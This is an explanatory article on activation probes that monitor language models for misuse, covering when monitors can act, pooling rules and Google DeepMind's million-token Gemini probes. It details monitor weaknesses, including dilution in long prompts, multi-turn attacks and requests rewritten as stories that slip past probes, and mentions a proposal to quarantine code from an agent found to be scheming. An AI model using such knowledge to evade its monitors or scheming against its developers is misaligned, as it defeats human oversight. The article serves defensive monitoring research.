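# When and over how many tokens to monitor a language model's activations

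## How a monitor reads activations and when it can act

Activation monitoring checks a language model for misuse or bad behaviour by reading its activations, the numbers it computes internally, rather than relying only on its input and output text. Developers want this check because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past the refusal. A second language model can read every conversation and look for trouble, but this takes much more computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues from the AI developer Anthropic, estimates that using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computation. Obtaining the activations takes almost no extra computation, since the main model already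 computes them to answer.

A developer using an activation monitor has to decide when to check (before the answer, while the model writes it, or afterwards) and how many tokens each judgement should cover. A late check may find harm only after it has happened. A judgement over too much text can miss a short dangerous passage, while judging thousands of tiny pieces separately creates many chances for a false alarm.

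### From text to a score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vector, drawing on earlier tokens. The vector for a given token at a given layer is an *activation*. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so it produces 80 activations for each token, each thousands of numbers long.

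A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$s_t = w \cdot a_t + b$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is the constant. The result $s_t$ is the token's *score*. The logistic function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns a score into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, +4 about 98% and −1 about 27%. To find $w$ and $b$, researchers collect texts labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and fit the values that best separate the two groups. They then pick a *threshold*, and the system acts on anything that scores above it.

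A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to keep false alarms rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences. Their probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, meaning that a random high-stakes conversation outscored a random low-stakes one more than nine times in ten. But with the threshold set so that only 1% of low-stakes conversations raised an alarm, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%. Even at that threshold, a service with a million low-stakes conversations a day would get ten thousand false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as the first stage of a cascade, where an alarm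 triggers a check by a monitor that needs more compute and the user notices nothing.

Probes can fill that role because they need so little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running one token through a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion.

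### A prompt all at once, an answer token by token

A model handles a request in two phases, described in detail in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025). During *prefill*, it processes the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During *decode*, it writes the remaining tokens one at a time, feeding each new token back in to get the next. Serving software may process a long prompt in chunks (*Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference*, 2025), but it can't compute the answer's tokens in parallel in the same way, because each depends on the ones before it.

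The model computes activations for every prompt token before it produces the first output token. A probe can run over all of them, and the service can hold back the answer until it has the result. A streaming monitor has to make decisions before the answer is complete. After forty output tokens, it can use only the activations for those tokens and the prompt.

In both phases, an activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones. Streaming probes rely on this to score each token as it arrives, since later tokens can't change the score. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes probes for 29 open models that produce a new score at every token and add less than 0.5% to the cost of serving the model. Even though all of a prompt's activations are available together, those for the opening sentence don't depend on the closing one. If a bland paragraph about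 fertiliser becomes alarming only because of the question that follows it, the evidence appears only in the activations for the question and later tokens.

Prompts also tend to be much longer than answers. Agrawal and colleagues tabulated public records of real traffic from 2024. In a Microsoft Azure coding service, the median prompt had 1,928 tokens and the median answer had 8. The medians were 928 and 41 in Azure's conversation service, and 6,345 and 30 for the Chinese chatbot Kimi. Most of the tokens a monitor could score are therefore in the prompt, which is one reason Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gave for studying prompts alone.

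### When an alarm can still change something

A monitor can first act just before the model answers. If the prompt scores above the threshold, the service can refuse or run a slower, better classifier before the user receives anything. However, this score is based only on the request, which can be ambiguous. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that attackers' prompts asking for help with hacking look very much like the everyday requests of people who defend computer systems.

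Once the model starts answering, a streaming monitor can use the model's own words as evidence and can stop the answer partway, but the user keeps whatever they have already received. The exact position of the alarm therefore matters in a way it doesn't for a prompt. An alarm at the tenth token of a dangerous recipe and one at the last token both count as detections, but the late one is little use because the user already has almost all of the recipe.

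A developer can also intervene when a model works as an agent, meaning that it acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. The model requests an action by writing a tool call, which has no effect until the surrounding software executes it, so a monitor can check the call first. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this, though it reads text rather than activations. Before each proposed action runs, the monitor allows it, pauses the task to ask for clarification, or blocks it.

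Checks can also run after the model has finished. Anthropic's safeguards plan pairs real-time classifiers, which block dangerous uses, with more powerful offline classifiers that look for jailbreaks. An offline check can use a bigger model and take more time, and it can help a developer fix a weakness before the next attempt to exploit it, but it cannot prevent the harm it finds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) addresses this problem for an AI agent that writes software. The developer promises to take the agent down if it turns out to be scheming, but by then its code may already be in a product. The paper therefore proposes that no code be deployed anywhere important until it has passed review. Because some detections will still come late, the plan also includes a quarantine, in which the developer traces everything the agent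 has contributed since its last clean check and removes it from every build.

### The timing condition

All of this comes down to one inequality. An intervention prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time from the start of the trouble to the alarm, $t_{\text{respond}}$ is the time from the alarm until the intervention takes effect, and $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the trouble to the harm itself.

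In a hypothetical case, a model writes 50 tokens a second, and a set of dangerous instructions becomes usable 200 tokens after it begins, so the monitor has four seconds to stop it. If the probe needs 30 tokens (0.6 seconds) to raise the alarm, a second classifier needs one second to confirm it, and the software needs 0.1 seconds to halt the stream, the total is 1.7 seconds and the monitor succeeds. If the same probe gives a result only when the answer is complete, at 1,000 tokens, it is 16 seconds too late, however accurate the result. While the second classifier runs, the model writes another 50 tokens unless the service pauses generation.

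Engineers who design automatic shutdown systems work with the same condition. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, uses the definition in the international standard IEC 61508-2, which is the period between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The counterpart in cars is the fault tolerant time interval, which Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, describe as the limit within which a vehicle must detect a fault and react to it. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, divides the response into the delays of the sensor, the decision logic, and the valve or switch that acts. Their total must be less than the process safety time, with an allowance for error in the trip setting. A common rule of thumb in industry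 is to keep the total below half the process safety time, but Dearden finds this somewhat arbitrary because the right margin depends on how much the equipment will slow down between services. The corresponding parts of a language-model monitor are the probe, the threshold along with any second check, and the software that stops the stream or the tool call.

It is hard to determine when the time a monitor has to act starts and ends. Dearden measures it from the trip point because it may be impossible to tell when the original fault happened. Jones and colleagues complain that even in the car industry, engineers fix the onset of the hazardous event by subjective judgement. The onset is harder to fix in text, since there is often no single token at which an answer becomes dangerous. Gu and colleagues handle this for agents by marking three steps in each unsafe run: the step $s$ at which the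 risk first becomes visible, the step $b$ that breaks the rules, and the last step $h$ at which stopping still prevents the harm, with $s \le b \le h$. A monitor that stops the agent after $b$ but no later than $h$ still prevents the harm, while one that stops it before $s$ acts too early. In their example, an agent handles personal data in its first two steps for a report it has permission to write, and an alarm at that point would block legitimate work. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, produced the annotations, so the accuracy of the three marks depends on how well it interpreted the runs.

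Responding to a safety incident can take longer than checking for one. In *AIR* (2026), a system that handles safety incidents in agents, checking took a small fraction of the agent's running time. Responding typically took about as long as the agent's own work, because the system had to repair the agent's environment through further tool calls.

Most research on probes does not test the timing condition. McKenzie and colleagues gave each conversation a single score and did not measure detection delay. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues judged only prompts, where the question is whether the check delays the answer. They argue that an ordinary probe on the prompt does not, but that a probe that needs extra text appended to the prompt may.

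### Turning many scores into one decision

A prompt of 5,000 tokens gives 5,000 scores, and the formula that turns them into one decision is called the *pooling rule*. Much later work starts from the rules in two 2025 studies. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on Llama-3.3-70B, including two that they believed were new to activation probing (softmax weighting and the maximum of rolling means). Their probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors while using roughly a millionth of the compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the exponential moving average for prompts about biological weapons. It did better than a dedicated classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, while a plain mean did worse than the smallest classifier they tried.

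In the formulas below, $n$ is the number of tokens and $s_t$ is the score of token $t$.

| Pooling rule | Pooled score | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t$ | All tokens equally |
| Last token | $s_n$ | The final activation alone |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | The single highest-scoring token |
| Softmax-weighted mean | $\frac{\sum_t e^{s_t/\varphi}\, s_t}{\sum_t e^{s_t/\varphi}}$ | All tokens, with more weight on high scores |
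| Attention-weighted mean | $\frac{\sum_t e^{q\cdot a_t}\,(v\cdot a_t)}{\sum_t e^{q\cdot a_t}}$ | All tokens, with weights that the probe learns |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} s_{i+k}$ | The highest-scoring stretch of $T$ tokens |
| Exponential moving average (EMA), then maximum | $\max_t E_t$, where $E_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)E_{t-1}$ and $E_0 = 0$ | The highest-scoring recent run of tokens |

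In the softmax rule, a very large temperature $\varphi$ makes all the weights equal and gives the mean, while a $\varphi$ close to zero gives the maximum. McKenzie and colleagues used $\varphi = 5$ and a window of $T = 40$ tokens for the rolling means.

The attention rule has two learned vectors. The first, $q$, determines how much weight each token gets, and the second, $v$, determines the token's score. The probe can therefore misclassify a conversation by putting too little weight on a telling word. In one conversation that McKenzie and colleagues examined, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the probe put most of its weight on the harmless-looking words "research" and "purposes" and classified the conversation as low-stakes. Kramár and colleagues point out that the attention rule takes little computation to update during an answer. Each new token changes all the weights, but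 the top and bottom of the fraction are both running sums, so the update only adds one term to each.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value Cunningham, Peng and colleagues chose, the EMA gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so the last four tokens carry about 94% of the total. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used the EMA to smooth scores during generation because it needs only one stored number. The 2025 study turns each score into a probability before averaging, but Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores when they restate the rule. The difference matters when a single harmless token scores high. Suppose one scores +8 among neighbours at −1. The average of the raw scores jumps to +3.5, almost as high as it would be after a long run of tokens at +4. The average of the probabilities reaches only about 0.63, because no token can contribute more than 1,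 whereas a long run at +4 would bring it to about 0.98, so a threshold of 0.8 would separate the two cases.

No rule works best on every task. In the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, attention, softmax and mean performed best, and the last token consistently performed badly. The two rules that take a maximum did well mainly on one set of medical dialogues. Their explanation is that whether a conversation is high-stakes usually depends on all of it, while in the medical dialogues a few specific words may decide it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looked for environmental, social and governance themes in text, found a different ranking: the last token was best for environmental content and the maximum for the other two.

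Reading only the last token is reasonable in principle, since its activation can draw on everything before it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling anyway, because the model compresses and filters earlier information on its way into any one activation, and pooling recovers some of what a single position loses. Results also depend on how researchers fit the probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found the maximum over tokens worse than the last token in all six cases it reports, by up to 0.10 AUROC, but the researchers had fitted the probe on last tokens only. The result is therefore evidence against scoring every token with a probe fitted on one position, and only weak evidence against using the maximum in general.

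### A short passage in a long input

Length changes the picture, because averages dilute. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens. A harmful passage takes up 50 of them, each with a score of +4, and the remaining 99,950 score −1. The mean is

$$\frac{50 \times 4 + 99{,}950 \times (-1)}{100{,}000} = -0.9975$$

An entirely harmless prompt of the same kind would average −1, a difference of only 0.0025. If harmless prompts differ from one another by even 0.01, no threshold can pick out the dangerous one. A rolling mean over 10 tokens reaches +4 once it lies wholly inside the passage, compared with −1 elsewhere, which is easy to detect.

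Softmax weighting helps only if the temperature suits the length. At $\varphi = 5$ the same prompt scores about −0.993, hardly better than the plain mean. At $\varphi = 1$ it scores −0.65, and at $\varphi = 0.5$ it reaches +3.6. At the two higher temperatures, each high-scoring token gets more weight than each of the others, but the others still dominate the average because there are two thousand times as many of them.

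Dilution can also happen in shorter prompts. McKenzie and colleagues noticed that their attention probe gave lower scores when they buried a high-stakes request in a low-stakes one, as in a prompt that asks for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. Their data sets contained nothing longer than about 4,000 tokens, so the mean's good performance in their comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform on long documents. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues attributed their mean probe's poor result to dilution and designed the EMA to fix it. Kramár and colleagues later encountered the long-prompt problem with Gemini.

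Longer windows also delay detection. With a threshold of 0, as the window moves from harmless text into the 50-token harmful passage, the mean over a 10-token window crosses the threshold at the third harmful token, and the mean over a 40-token window crosses it at the ninth. The mean over a 1,000-token window never crosses it, because it is only −0.75 even when the window contains the whole passage.

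### Many chances for a false alarm

Very short windows bring back the opposite problem. Any rule that takes a maximum raises an alarm if a single position exceeds the threshold, and a long text has a great many positions. If each harmless position raises a false alarm with probability $p$, and the positions are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ positions is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

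With $p = 0.00001$, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1% over 1,000 positions and about 63% over 100,000. A threshold that rarely flags harmless short chats would therefore flag most long documents, even harmless ones. To get back to 1% over 100,000 positions, the developer would have to lower $p$ to about one in ten million, which requires a higher threshold that will miss some real harm.

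Averaging over a window also lowers $p$ by cancelling isolated spikes. The single token at +8 among neighbours at −1 would trigger a maximum rule at any threshold below 8, but a 10-token window containing it averages −0.1.

Neighbouring positions are not independent, because their activations reflect much the same context and two successive 10-token windows share nine tokens. False alarms therefore tend to cluster, which makes the chance of at least one alarm, for a given $p$, smaller than the formula gives. The size of the difference depends on the model and the text, so a developer has to measure the false positive rate on harmless inputs of the same length as those the monitor will run on in use.

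## Screening prompts of up to a million tokens: Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's researchers faced both dilution and accumulating false alarms when they built probes for Gemini, whose 2.5 models accept prompts of about a million tokens. A prompt that long can hold several complete code repositories, and a request for help with an attack may take up only a few dozen of its tokens. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published results on Gemini 2.5 Flash for one kind of misuse, requests for help with hacking. Their probes classify only the prompt.

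Google trained nearly all of the probes on short prompts. Probes that averaged over the whole input missed most of the attacks in very long prompts. A probe that averaged over ten tokens at a time and took the highest average missed about 3%. Google drew on these findings for the probes it runs in its public Gemini products, but the published error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

### Short prompts for training, long prompts for testing

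The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Computer security specialists chose and labeled the short attacks, which had fewer than 10,000 tokens each. The researchers left out long prompts because training on them takes a lot of computing resources.

To make long harmless prompts for testing, Google's researchers started from real coding requests. Gemini generated a list of several GitHub repositories related to each request. The researchers kept those with permissive licences and added their code before or after the request until the prompt was close to the model's maximum length. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the long attacks in much the same way, placing a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository.

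Every long attack is therefore a complete, compact request next to harmless code, which is the easiest arrangement for a probe that looks at a few neighbouring tokens. The study does not test attacks that split a request across many files. A probe with a short window might still detect them, because the activation at a late token can draw on everything before it.

### A threshold that no long prompt influenced

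The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates:

$$L(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $e_i(\tau)$ is the error rate on data set $i$ at threshold $\tau$. The weight $w_i$ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a past breach worked. Real attacks are very rare, so the researchers wanted to almost never flag ordinary users, but they accepted some false alarms on security questions.

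Google set the threshold using validation data that contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. With those two sets, the formula reduces to $(50 \times \text{FPR} + 5 \times \text{FNR})/55$, so an extra percentage point of false alarms is worth accepting only if it removes more than ten percentage points of misses. The same threshold then applies to prompts of 900,000 tokens, which is a severe test for any rule that takes a maximum.

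The results depend heavily on the weight given to missed attacks. In an earlier version of the work that weight was 1, and the researchers raised it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. They report both sets of results. With the higher weight, the share of long attacks missed by the probe they eventually selected fell from 9.96% to 3.03%, but its false positive rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0.37% to 1.23%. The miss rate of another probe, produced by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, fell from 30.30% to 4.76%. Because a change in weighting can lower one error rate while raising the other, a miss rate for long prompts is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

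### MultiMax and the attention-weighted window

All the newer probes first take activations from a layer about halfway through the model. They pass the activation for each token $t$ through a small neural network, with two layers of width 100, to get a vector $y_t$. The probes differ in how they turn up to a million of these vectors into one number.

The first new rule, *MultiMax*, has several *heads*. Each head $h$ is a learned vector $v_h$ that gives every token a score, and the rule keeps only the highest score from each head and adds them up:

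$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{t}\; v_h \cdot y_t$$

Different heads can respond to different signs of an attack, at different places in the prompt. Adding harmless code can't lower any head's maximum, so the rule avoids dilution. But more code can raise a maximum, and the chance of raising at least one grows with the number of heads.

The second rule is a compromise. It starts from the maximum of rolling means, which McKenzie and colleagues had used with a window of 40 tokens, shortens the window to 10 and replaces the plain mean with an attention-weighted one. For the window ending at token $t$, one head computes

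$$r_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}$$

and the probe's output is the largest $r_t$ in the prompt. The vector $q$ sets how much each token counts, as in an ordinary attention probe, but a token now competes for weight with nine neighbours and not with a million others. Harmless text outside the window can't dilute the passage inside it.

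The window also damps isolated spikes, though less reliably than a plain mean would, because a single odd token can still set off the alarm if the probe has learned to weight it heavily. If a window contains one token scoring +8 and nine scoring −1, the average is −0.1 with equal weights, but +3.5 if the probe gives the first token nine times the weight of each of the others.

A probe can use one formula in training and another when it runs. The researchers trained some probes with attention over the whole prompt or over windows, then ran them with MultiMax, since the learned vectors can be used in either formula.

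### What happened at a million tokens

The table gives error rates on short and long prompts at the threshold set on short ones, using the 5:2:50 weighting. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself rather than a probe. The model reads the whole prompt with instructions to decide whether it is an attack.

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
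|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, EMA then maximum | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Trained with attention, run with MultiMax | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% |
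| Rolling attention window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Rolling attention window, 20 heads | 0.5% | 1.0% | 11.37% | 5.19% |
| Trained with rolling windows, run with MultiMax | 0.5% | 1.85% | 8.12% | 1.73% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.74% | 4.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The two probes that average over the whole prompt became nearly useless on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues say the attention probe raises too many false alarms on long prompts, but in their results it raised none and missed 87.88% of attacks. The likelier explanation is that the many other tokens in a long prompt dilute the attack's share of the attention weight. For a 50-token attack to carry half of the total weight in a million-token prompt, each of its tokens needs about 20,000 times the weight of an average token elsewhere. In a 5,000-token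 prompt the ratio is about 100, and training on short prompts only requires the probe to learn this smaller ratio.

Comparing the attention probe with the selected probe best isolates the effect of the pooling rule, because both use the same small network, attention weighting and short training data. They missed similar shares of short attacks, 9.98% and 8.58%, but their miss rates on long attacks differed by 85 percentage points.

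Rules that take a maximum over single tokens or very short averages fail in the opposite way. At the same threshold, the 20-head MultiMax probe flagged about one in ninety short harmless prompts and more than four in five long ones. Its 0.0% miss rate means little, because a monitor that flagged every long prompt would also miss nothing. The number of heads can't fully explain the false alarms, since the rolling probe with 20 heads flagged only 1.0% of long harmless prompts. Probes run with MultiMax also varied widely between random starts, so another run could have produced a much lower false alarm rate or an even higher one.

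The EMA probe also did badly, flagging 13.55% of long harmless prompts, perhaps partly because of how the researchers trained it. Both linear probes lack the small neural network. In a side experiment on public data sets with the open model Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe trained with the same software had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. The researchers attributed this gap to settings they had tuned for larger probes. With better training, the EMA probe might raise fewer false alarms, so the study is stronger evidence against a whole-prompt average than against the EMA.

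The figures for the selected probe rest on few prompts. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks and 812 long harmless prompts, so 3.03% would be seven missed attacks and 1.23% would be ten false alarms. (The study's list of test sets gives 1,718 long attacks, but the researchers also describe dropping 1,711 of the original 2,147 because the same requests appeared in the training data.) With counts this small, sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 1.5% to 6% for the misses and 0.7% to 2.3% for the false alarms. These ranges are narrow enough to establish that the window beats whole-prompt attention, but too wide to rank it against the other good probes in the table.

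The harmless long prompts are also all coding requests padded with code. No test used long harmless documents about security, such as a collection of incident reports. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of short harmless security requests. If a long document contained twenty such passages and each triggered the probe independently at that rate, the probe would flag the document about 75% of the time. Passages in one document aren't independent, so the true rate would probably be lower, but there is little reason to expect it to be as low as 1.23%.

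### Paying to train on long prompts

A developer could also keep the attention probe and train it on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues tried this, the share of long attacks the probe missed fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false alarm rate of 1.17%. The formula can therefore handle a million tokens if training pushes the weights far enough apart.

Training probes on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones because of the amount of data that had to be moved. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, stored at two bytes each, a single layer's activations for one million-token prompt take up about 8 gigabytes, and a few hundred such prompts take up terabytes. The researchers could keep a whole training set of short prompts in their processors' memory and go through it repeatedly. For long prompts, they had to swap data in and out, use smaller batches and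 write special loading software, which alone increased processor utilization about fivefold.

Training on long prompts gave a slightly lower error (2.38%) than AlphaEvolve's final design (2.53%) or the selected probe (2.64%), using the researchers' combined weighted error over all nine test sets. They conclude that a better pooling rule can replace long training data almost entirely. That seems fair for the rolling window. It is less clear for AlphaEvolve's design, because the search that produced it used some long prompts to grade candidate programs, though none as training data.

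The printed combined errors don't match the stated weights. Applying those weights to the nine published error rates gives about 3.9% for the probe trained on long prompts and 4.2% for each of the other two, so the gap stays small. In another comparison, the order changes. The printed totals put the linear mean probe (6.18%) ahead of the EMA probe (8.63%), even though the linear mean probe missed 99% of long attacks, while the stated weights give about 12.3% and 8.5%. The separate error rates on long prompts are a safer guide than any of the totals.

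A factor of 22 matters more when a developer trains many probes. Training one probe costs little compared with running Gemini, so a company could easily pay 22 times as much once. But the researchers trained every kind of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best on validation data, and the AlphaEvolve search tried about 2,500 designs. At that scale, the cost determines whether the search is feasible. The researchers do not report results for a rolling-window probe trained on long prompts, which might beat both.

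The window doesn't help when prompts in use are about as long as the training prompts. On the public data sets, the ordinary attention probe and the rolling one had almost the same median AUROC, 0.983 and 0.979 respectively.

### Keeping the cost in proportion to length

Recomputing an attention probe's average from scratch after each of a million tokens would take about 500 billion steps. Running sums avoid this, and Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers per head are enough.

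Write $u_n = q \cdot y_n$ for the quantity that sets token $n$'s weight and $c_n = v \cdot y_n$ for its score. The probe stores the current average $A_n$ and the sum of weights so far, $Z_n = \sum_{j \le n} e^{u_j}$. When another token arrives, the sum becomes $Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{u_{n+1}}$, and the new average is

$$A_{n+1} = \frac{Z_n A_n + e^{u_{n+1}} c_{n+1}}{Z_{n+1}}$$

The new token's share of the total weight is $\beta_{n+1} = e^{u_{n+1}}/Z_{n+1}$, and the old tokens together have the remaining $1-\beta_{n+1}$. Substituting these gives

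$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(c_{n+1} - A_n)$$

The average moves towards the new score by a fraction $\beta_{n+1}$. The software can then discard the activation, so the work grows in proportion to the number of tokens while memory use stays constant. In practice, the software stores the logarithm of $Z_n$ because a sum of a million exponentials can exceed the largest number the hardware can represent.

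The same formula explains why the probe is weak on long prompts. Suppose the average is −1 and the next token has a weight of 20 and a score of +4. If the earlier weights add up to 1,000, the average rises to about −0.90. If they add up to a million, it rises only to about −0.9999. A token of a given weight therefore moves an attention probe's average less as the prompt grows, whereas an EMA always moves the same fraction of the way toward the latest score.

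The derivation requires a fixed $q$ and a single round of attention, so a probe that stacked several rounds couldn't use the shortcut. The rolling window takes just as little compute and memory, because it needs only the last ten weights and scores and the highest window average so far. For a prompt that arrives all at once, one pass gives the answer even without the update, and the main benefit of the update is that the service never has to hold a million activations in memory. The update matters more for probes that run during generation.

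The small neural network accounts for most of the remaining computation. In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) built a ten-head MultiMax probe with about 412,000 parameters for the open model Qwen3.5-9B. Using each parameter once per token adds less than 0.005% to the computation of a 9-billion-parameter model. They still consider MultiMax computationally demanding, because their own probe avoids running a network at every position. It reuses a small module that some models already run to speed up generation by drafting tokens ahead of time.

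### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

Even a 1.23% false positive rate would be awkward if the service refused every flagged prompt. Among a million long prompts of which a hundred were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 97 and flag about 12,300 harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the probe with a language model in a cascade that has two thresholds:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask the language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{attack} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

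In the simpler kind of cascade, the second model checks every alarm. Here the probe decides alone when its score is clearly high or clearly low, and the language model checks the doubtful prompts. These include prompts that scored slightly too low to raise an alarm, so the language model can catch some attacks the probe alone would have missed.

To choose the thresholds, the researchers start with the language model classifying every validation prompt. They sort the prompts by probe score and reassign them to the probe from either end, which classifies the lowest-scoring prompts as harmless and the highest-scoring as attacks. Each reassignment saves one call to the language model but may add error. The researchers always choose the reassignments that add the least error per call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies a prompt that the language model gets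 wrong. The procedure gives the lowest error available for each number of calls to the language model.

A service could reach a cost between those of two of these settings by choosing between them at random for each prompt. An attacker could exploit that randomness by sending the same request until it got through, but the setting with the lowest error doesn't require any.

The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The paper is inconsistent about the share of prompts this cascade passed to Flash. The main results and the account of the error bars give about 8%, while the explanation of the algorithm gives about 3% for the same setting. One fiftieth of the cost would imply 2% if every prompt cost the same to check. On any of these figures, Flash handled fewer than one prompt in ten. The error ranges of most settings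 overlap, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

The share of prompts deferred can also be misleading when lengths differ this much, because one prompt of a million tokens contains as much text as a thousand prompts of a thousand tokens. The researchers report the cascade's combined error but not its error on long prompts, where each deferral takes the most computation. They also don't report how long deferral would delay the first word of an answer. A second model reading 900,000 tokens could delay a legitimate user considerably.

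On long inputs, the selected probe missed fewer attacks than any of the three language models, but it raised more false alarms. Flash missed 6.06% of long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.42%, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.41%. In the cascade, Flash also gave lower error than Pro at every level of cost, even with Pro's reasoning tokens counted as free.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Joshua Engels, a co-author of the Gemini study, favors language models for most classification tasks and probes for those where speed and cost are the main concerns. Speed and cost are clearly major concerns when screening prompts of a million tokens.

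### Attacks that length does not explain

The selected probe did much worse on attacks that were difficult for other reasons. It missed 26.25% of attacks that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, about twice the 13.51% that Flash missed. The training set had only 41 such attacks, which seems at least as likely a cause as the probe's ten-token window. A window that short could miss intent spread over a whole conversation, but the attention probe, which pools every token, missed even more of these attacks (35.91%).

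Attackers did even better when they rewrote their requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each short attack into a story or scenario containing the request. A rewrite might accidentally make a request harmless, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it passed the monitor and a second model judged the answer at least as harmful as the one a Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. The selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks and Flash missed 20.65%. The EMA probe missed only 14.15%, but mostly because it flagged conversations more readily, including 75.41% of harmless ones about security. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

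Outside research also supports using maxima. Zhang and colleagues inserted passages of personal information into documents cut to 2,048 tokens and trained probes to find them. MultiMax classified all 100 test documents correctly, while a probe that averaged the activations into a single vector before classifying them was right on 72%. This is the same dilution effect on a different model and task. However, the documents were about 450 times shorter than the Gemini prompts, and the training and test documents were the same length, so the result doesn't show whether a threshold carries over to longer inputs.

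The same researchers trained MultiMax to recognise unsafe prompts in one data set and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, no better than the simple probe it had beaten on the first data set. Prompt length didn't cause the drop, since most of the training prompts had fewer than 50 tokens. A pooling rule that stops harmless text from hiding a signal doesn't help if the probe has learned the wrong signal.

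*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared pooling rules for detecting false statements in long answers, using three models and two length limits. Taking the maximum gave the highest average AUROC in all six conditions. For Mistral-Nemo, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 8.1 points to 12.1 when the limit rose from 256 tokens to 1,024, but the prompts and the mix of true and false answers also changed. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it would not reveal the problem that made the 20-head MultiMax probe flag most long prompts.

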